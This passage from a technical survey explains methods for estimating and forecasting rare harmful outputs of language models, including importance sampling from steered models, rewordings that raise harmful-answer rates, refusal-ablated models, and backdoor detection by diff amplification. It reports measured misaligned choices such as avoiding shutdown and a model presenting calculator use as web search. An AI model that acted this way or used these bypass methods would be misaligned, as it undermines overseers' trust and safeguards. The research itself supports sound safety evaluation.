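The method also works for failures unrelated to refusals. Angell and colleagues estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flatter the user (sycophancy) or make up facts (hallucination), using 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. One asks about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. A larger model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted if both scores were at least 50. The coherence score was needed to exclude garbled text, which strong steering can produce.

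Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions. Angell and colleagues chose questions that elicit these traits fairly often so that plain sampling could provide a reference. Both traits would be far rarer on a typical harmless question.

### Rewording the request

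Because each estimate takes little compute, it is practical to test many wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests, without asking it to get around any safeguards. It refused to reword the other four, which concerned biosecurity. Rewording a request often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. The table gives their estimates for two requests.

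| Request | Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the increase, and it doesn't show whether a typical rewording is riskier than the original. But plain sampling confirms that the riskiest rewordings do produce harmful answers more often. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the riskiest rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

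Some of the increase may come from changes in meaning. In one original request, the user wants to dispute a card payment to trick a shop into a refund. The rewording drops the word "trick" and asks for help proceeding legally. Angell and colleagues consider the rewordings generally equivalent to the originals, but a model could reasonably treat these two requests differently.

Even so, a very low risk for one wording is poor evidence about the risk when someone else words the same request differently. Testers need estimates for many wordings. Angell and colleagues also use these estimates to predict the worst risk among prompts they haven't tested.

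### An estimate of five in a trillion

The smallest estimate in the table, for Phi-4, is 5 in a trillion. If that were the true risk, plain sampling of 10,000 answers would have a 1 in 20 million chance of finding a harmful one. Measuring the risk to within 10% this way would take about 20 trillion answers.

For 500 samples to give an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹², the weights of all the harmful answers must add up to 500 × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. Every harmful answer in the sample was therefore at least 400 million times more likely under the unsafe version than under Phi-4. So Phi-4 would almost never give the harmful answers that its unsafe version wrote, though it might give other harmful answers that aren't in the sample.

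Suppose the original model also gives a second type of harmful answer with a probability of one in a million, and the unsafe version gives it equally rarely. In 99.95% of runs with 500 samples, no answer of that type would appear, and the estimate would still be about 5 in a trillion. The true risk would be about 200,000 times that.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* includes a bound showing that an estimate from far too few samples is usually too low, because the rare answers with large weights haven't turned up yet. Very small estimates are therefore the most suspect. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero, presumably because no sampled answer counted as harmful, but a rewording of the same question had a risk of 14%.

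Ten thousand harmless plain answers would support an upper limit of only about 3 in 10,000 on the rate of harmful answers. A smaller upper limit requires an argument that the unsafe version covers every way the original can fail, and the samples alone can't show that it does.

### What truncation does to the estimate

Without a cutoff, the steered copy can produce anything the original can. A cutoff in the tester's sampler breaks this support condition. For example, suppose the first token decides whether an answer is harmful, and it has only four possible values.

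| First token | Answer | Original model | Unsafe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | Refusal | 0.9990 | 0.50 |
| "Sorry" | Refusal | 0.0007 | 0.08 |
| "Sure" | Harmful | 0.0002 | 0.40 |
| "Here" | Harmful | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

With full sampling, "Sure" gets a weight of 0.0002/0.40 = 0.0005 and "Here" gets 0.0001/0.02 = 0.005. The average estimate is 0.40 × 0.0005 + 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0003, which equals the true query risk. The cases below apply a top-k cutoff of 2 at different points in this calculation.

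| Sampling from the unsafe version | Probabilities used in the weights | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full for both models | 0.00030 |
| Top 2 | Unsafe version's rescaled to match the cutoff | 0.00020 |
| Top 2 | Full for both models | 0.00022 |
| Full | Original model's cut to its own top 2 | 0 |

Sampling from the top two tokens leaves only "I" and "Sure", so the estimate loses everything that "Here" contributes. This error isn't visible in the output. With 1,000 samples, the truncated estimate looks more precise than the correct one, varying by only about 4% between runs compared with about 8%, because the answers with the large weight are missing.

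If the tester truncates the sampling but computes weights from the full probabilities, the estimate has a second error. After the cutoff, "Sure" comes up about 44% of the time, but its weight is based on the original 40%, so the estimate counts it 11% too heavily. In this example, that happens to partly offset the missing "Here". In long answers, the second error can outweigh the first. If the cutoff removes 2% of the unsafe version's probability at each of 100 tokens, the estimate counts the surviving answers about 7.5 times too heavily.

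The zero in the last row is correct for a product that keeps only the top two tokens, since neither harmful opening can reach a user, but wrong for one that samples from the full distribution. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026), which weights possible first tokens by their probability, also matches those weights to the decoder being evaluated. Doing this can require information about more than the most likely tokens. For 93 of 1,000 prompts on one model, the paper's stored list of 100 tokens wasn't enough to determine where a nucleus cutoff would fall, because the total probability of the remaining tokens was unknown.

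Checking that the weights average 1 across all samples, including harmless ones, catches some of these mistakes. In the example, full weights on truncated samples average 1.11, which reveals the mismatch. Correctly rescaled weights average 0.9992, even though a third of the risk is missing. The shortfall equals the probability that the original model gives to the deleted tokens, which is too small to notice when the harmful answers are rare.

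Mixing in the original model restores the missing answers only if the tester adds the original's full distribution after applying any cutoff, because a cutoff applied to the blend removes them again. Switching back to the original model partway through an answer doesn't restore an opening like "Here", because the truncated copy has already written the first token.

### How a cutoff gets in unnoticed

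A tester can introduce these errors without choosing to truncate. In 2024, the documentation for Hugging Face's library, which many researchers use to run models, listed a default top-k of 50. Another widely used program, vLLM, has a different default. According to its documentation, it returns log-probabilities computed before temperature and any cutoff are applied. These values are right for untruncated sampling at temperature 1, but otherwise they don't describe the distribution that produced the text. A setting makes vLLM return the processed values instead.

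Developers have met the same problem in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a 2025 report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, notes that top-p or top-k sampling "violates the principles of importance sampling" when the model under training can still choose tokens that the sampler excluded. To fix this, DeepSeek records which tokens the sampler kept and applies the same restriction to both models. This makes training more stable, but it would not correct the error in a safety test, because neither model could choose "Here" and the estimate would still be about 0.0002.

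A truncated estimate can be useful as a lower bound, provided the weights match the sampling. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) searches for memorized text among the tokens that a cutoff keeps and presents the probability it finds as a lower bound. A lower bound may be enough to show that a model is dangerous, but it can't show that a model is safe.

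Engineers also use "truncated importance sampling" to mean capping large weights instead of deleting tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as accepting a small bias in return for bounded variance. When estimating rare harm, the bias is always downwards and may not be small. In the example, a cap of 0.001 would cut the weight of "Here" to a fifth of its value and lower the average estimate from 0.0003 to 0.00022.

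### Uneven weights, judges and longer tasks

Even with no cutoff, a few answers can carry most of the total weight. Researchers measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted harmful answers that would be as informative. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) reran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples and got effective sample sizes of only 1 to 6, with estimates 31% to 129% away from the reference. In one category of that rerun, the proposal gave harmful answers slightly less often than the original model did (2.3% against 2.6%), so better settings might have produced much better results. A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either. In the example with a top-2 cutoff, all the harmful answers have equal weights, but the estimate is still a third too low.

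Judge errors also distort the estimate more here than in plain sampling. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one refusal that is twice as likely under the original model as under the unsafe version. Its weight is 2, so in a run of 500 samples it adds 0.004 to the estimate, which is 40 times a true risk of 1 in 10,000. The same mistake among 10,000 answers sampled from the original model would add 0.0001. The false flags that distort the estimate most are easy to find, because a person can read the few flagged answers with the largest weights. Harm that the judge misses is harder to correct, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model could write harmful answers that evade detection.

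Steering requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most outside testing of commercial models. Angell and colleagues suggest that testers might build proposals using only the ability to start a model's reply and read its output logits, but they haven't tried it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only prompts and replies, and applies it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the method estimates how often artificial prompts, which a program generates from random numbers, cause extremely long or repetitive replies under greedy decoding, so it can't reveal a rare answer to an ordinary request.

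All of Angell and colleagues' experiments use single prompts and models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. In principle, the only change needed for a reasoning model is that the weight must cover the reasoning tokens as well as the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. But long reasoning could make the weights vary widely. If the log of each token's ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the log of the weight would have a standard deviation of about 7 over 5,000 tokens, and weights would routinely differ by factors of a thousand or more. Switching back to the original model early would avoid this, provided a short unsafe opening is enough to steer the rest of the reasoning.

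Multi-turn conversations also require a simulated user. The simulator's probabilities cancel out of the weights because it behaves the same way with both models. But the estimate would then apply to conversations with the simulator rather than with real users, and as the rewordings show, small differences in what a user types can change the risk a thousandfold.

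## Forecasting rare failures at deployment scale

A test might cover a thousand prompts, but a deployed model answers millions that the testers never saw. Even if the testers knew the exact query risk of every prompt they tried, they would still have to estimate the risk of the worst untested one. Researchers have tried two kinds of extrapolation. One extends the trend among the riskiest tested prompts to a larger number of prompts. The other measures failures in a less safe version of the model and uses them to estimate how often the original would fail.

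### Extending the trend among the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, start with each test prompt's query risk, which they call its elicitation probability. They assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Let Q(n) be the level of query risk that only one prompt in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 prompts gives a rough estimate of Q(1,000), but estimating Q(100,000) from it requires extrapolation.

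They first convert each risk p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as the worst flood in a century, shows that the maxima of many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = a·ψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast:

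ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a, and Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

In a test of 1,000 prompts, the ten highest scores range from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000. If the fitted line gives a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 at the first point and 1 in 100,000 at the second, then a is about −12.63 and b is about −37.77. For 100,000 prompts, ln n is 11.51, so the score is −2.08 and the forecast risk is 0.00034.

A simpler way to do the same calculation is to write the risk as 10^(−d). Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies d by a constant factor, which is 5/6 here.

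| Number of prompts, n | d | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.17 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.47 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.89 | 1 in 780 |

Q(n) is a typical value for the riskiest of n prompts, and the actual maximum exceeds it about 63% of the time. The line also gives the share of prompts above any chosen risk. In this example, about 1 prompt in 100 million has a risk above 1%. Jones and colleagues forecast the aggregate risk by randomly sampling risks from the test results and the extended tail.

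Because the line is fitted to only ten points, a few unusual prompts can tilt it. If the line gave a risk of 2 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000 at the top 1 in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be four times as high.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts per topic. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also tested for misaligned choices by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities through 100,000 system prompts, then asking it two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying its own weights elsewhere.

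The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so 1 means a forecast is off by a factor of ten in either direction. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a fixed harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts that make a key harmful word likely | 0.8 | 3.7 |
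| Aggregate risk of the fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, which is large, but the probabilities span many orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten when they used 900 test prompts and 90,000 deployment prompts. With nearly the same numbers of prompts, the average error was 1.2. If both figures describe similar forecasts, the other 14% were off by a factor of at least about 200 on average, and by far more if most of the 86% were well within a factor of ten.

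The fitted line also underestimated the highest misuse risk less often, 34% of the time compared with 72% for the bell curve.

The error for misaligned choices was very small partly because some cases were easy: some test prompts already made the misaligned answer likely. When no test prompt gave it a probability above 50%, the error rose to 0.19. For averages over ten questions, the fitted line was about as accurate as the bell curve. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended conversations.

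The largest deployments in these tests had about a thousand times as many prompts as the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but they couldn't check this because measuring the true risks would cost too much.

### Using the probability of one fixed sentence

Estimating the query risk of 100,000 prompts by sampling would take an enormous number of answers. For most of the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues instead wrote one harmful sentence per topic and computed its exact probability after each prompt. This takes one model run per prompt and can measure probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling.

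Recording only the top k tokens would often make this calculation impossible. If the model would normally refuse, the first word of the harmful sentence might not be in the top 20, and the list would give only an upper limit on its probability. Treating that probability as zero would make the whole sentence's probability zero and its score minus infinity, so the prompt couldn't be used to fit a line. The method needs only the ten riskiest prompts, but in a well-defended model even those may include a token outside the top 20.

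The shortcut also leaves out every other wording of the same information, so it understates each prompt's risk. It would still rank the prompts correctly if the chosen sentence made up the same share of harmful answers after every prompt, but that share probably varies. For example, a prompt that asks for a poem could have a high query risk and almost no chance of producing the chosen sentence.

To check whether the approach works for harmful answers in general, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a keyword for the topic. Forecasts of the highest risk were off by an average of 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest risk in the test would stay the highest gave an error of 0.47. This test is more realistic than the one with fixed sentences, but it covers a smaller range of prompt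 numbers. It also covers much more common failures, since 500 answers can't reliably measure a risk of 1 in 10,000.

### Forecasting the risk of unseen rewordings

Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with query risks estimated by importance sampling. They had risk estimates for 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, and they randomly assigned 30% to a test set and 70% to a simulated deployment. From the test set, they predicted the chance that the riskiest of n deployment prompts would exceed a threshold τ:

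P(highest risk > τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a risk of at most τ. If 1% of the test prompts have a risk above τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will too is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The predictions closely matched the results in the deployment set.

This calculation doesn't assume any particular shape for the tail, but if no test prompt exceeds the threshold, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. Because the random split placed rewordings of practically every request in both sets, the result shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, but doesn't show that it can do so for new kinds of request. Angell and colleagues suggest using their risk estimates in the extreme-value method, which would allow forecasts for thresholds above the highest risk in the test, but they didn't try it.

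### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in the forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, keep the prompt fixed and vary the model. They use Qwen 3 4B and an altered copy from which someone has removed the internal direction associated with refusing. At each step, they blend the logits of the two models:

z_α = α · z_original + (1 − α) · z_altered

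At α = 0 the blended model is the altered copy, and at α = 1 it is the original. The method samples answers at several values of α and measures how often the model complies. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, using only the values of α at which the model complies less than half the time, and extends the line to α = 1.

A simple case shows why a straight line might work. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that the first token alone decides between refusing ("I") and complying ("Sure"). Blending the logits makes the log-odds of "Sure" change linearly with α, and when the probability is small, the log-odds nearly equal the log-probability. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.9 in the altered copy and 0.0001 in the original, the blended model complies 34% of the time at α = 0.25 and 2.9% at α = 0.5. Both rates are easy to measure, and a line through their logarithms gives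 about 0.0002 at α = 1. This is twice the true value because the curve still bends slightly in this range.

Real answers depend on many tokens, so the straight line is only an empirical pattern, and Pernice and Aranguri say it may not hold in other settings. It can also hide a second way for the model to fail. Suppose the original model has a 0.001 probability of opening with "Here" and complying, and altering the model doesn't make this opening more common. The true risk is then 0.0011. "Here" has little effect on the two measured rates, so the forecast rises only to about 0.0003, roughly a quarter of the true risk.

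To test the method, they took harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row. They checked how well its forecasts separated requests that got a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those that never did. The method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it outperformed importance sampling. This test measures how well the method ranks requests, not how close its probabilities are to the true ones. The importance sampling baseline drew from the fully altered copy, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

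Extrapolation needs no weights for individual answers, so a tester could apply it to a long conversation or an entire automated attack, provided each run ends in a clear pass or fail. But the blending step needs both models' logits for the whole vocabulary. If a cutoff deletes a token from either model's distribution, its logit in that model becomes minus infinity and the token disappears from every blend of the two models.

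### Amplifying what training changed

The same kind of arithmetic can exaggerate a difference between models instead of bridging it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) compares a model before and after a round of training and samples from

z_amplified = z_after + β · (z_after − z_before)

where β sets the strength. In one experiment, Goodfire's researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. On an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave harmful answers about once in 10,000 tries. With amplification, it did so about once in 30.

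A second experiment amplified a model with a planted backdoor, which makes it repeat a hateful phrase when a trigger appears in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in about 1 in 5,000 answers, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. In a third experiment, a small OLMo model refused a request in all 50,000 tries after 5% of a training run, while the amplified version complied once in 25 tries. By the end of the run, the ordinary model complied once in 100 tries, so amplification had revealed the change long before plain sampling could.

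These amplified rates don't show how common a behaviour is in the real model. For a choice between two tokens,

amplified odds = odds after × (odds after / odds before)^β

If β is 1, a token whose odds rose from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 during training has amplified odds of 1 in 100. A token whose odds rose from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a million has the same amplified odds, although it is a hundred times rarer in the trained model. A harmful token whose odds didn't change during training isn't amplified.

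Goodfire therefore presents the method as a way to find behaviours and leaves measuring them to other tools. Importance sampling could in principle measure them, with the amplified model as the proposal. But the fine-tuning and OLMo experiments sampled with top-p at 0.95, which would break the support condition. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) also amplifies logit differences to look for behaviours that fine-tuning introduced.

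### Failures that the test never sampled

The Gumbel line can give a wrong forecast even if users send exactly the kinds of prompts that testers expected. If 1 prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time, the earlier test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt. A deployment with 100,000 prompts would contain about ten. If the test contained none, the forecast for the highest risk in deployment would still be 0.00034, when the true value is 0.5.

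In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse this error mathematically and find that fitting a line to the top ten scores inherently tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer direction. Missing a group of dangerous prompts can outweigh this tendency. The forecast can also be too high or too low if the tail is curved instead of straight. In real chatbot conversations, the shape of the tail varied widely between sample sizes and between the several measures they examined, including toxicity and the probability of certain harmful first tokens.

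Their remedy is to train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In their main language experiment, a small Qwen model must keep a password secret, and the risk is the probability that its next token is the password. Each pool of 935 prompts contains about three strong attacks generated by an optimization program, so a test of 44 prompts usually includes no strong attacks. The training procedure repeatedly splits the pool into a test set and a deployment set, makes a forecast from the test set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error on the deployment set.

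Training can make a model's failures easier to forecast by making them more likely. In a simpler version of the experiment, the forecast chance of leaking the password on the riskiest prompt was 35% before training, while the true chance was 93%. After training, both were about 98%. To prevent this, Schwarzer and Niekum block the parts of each training update that would raise a prompt's risk.

With that safeguard, training reduced the squared error of the worst-case forecast (measured on log-probabilities) about 60-fold for passwords the model hadn't seen in training. Ordinary training against leaks made the model similarly safe but improved the forecast less than 20-fold, and it changed the model's behaviour on normal conversations far more. However, the training pools contained the same type of attack as the final test, so the experiment doesn't show that this training would make forecasts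 reliable for a type of attack nobody had thought to include.

### Comparing forecasts with rates after release

Developers can check a forecast against what a model does after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4. They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each and had GPT-5.4 write a replacement. An automatic grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. After release, they used the same grader on GPT-5.4's real conversations.

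Simulating deployment measures rates directly instead of extrapolating the tail of a distribution. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 models. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, OpenAI could compare the simulation with its usual set of difficult prompts in 13 cases. Predictions of the direction of change were correct in 12 of these cases using the simulation and in 7 using the difficult prompts.

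Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were about as accurate as simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates barely changed. The simulation did better than this assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

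They traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, particularly in how tools behaved. Changes in what users typed mattered less. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This result is encouraging for forecasts of ordinary use, but attackers may change their prompts much more once they learn how a new model responds. Jones and colleagues didn't test their forecasts against that kind of change either.

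Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so OpenAI also replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

The same grader produced both the forecasts and the rates after release, so comparing them can't reveal harm that the grader consistently misses. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages. Forecasting anything rarer would require extrapolation, and OpenAI's comparison doesn't test whether extrapolated rates would match those seen after release.
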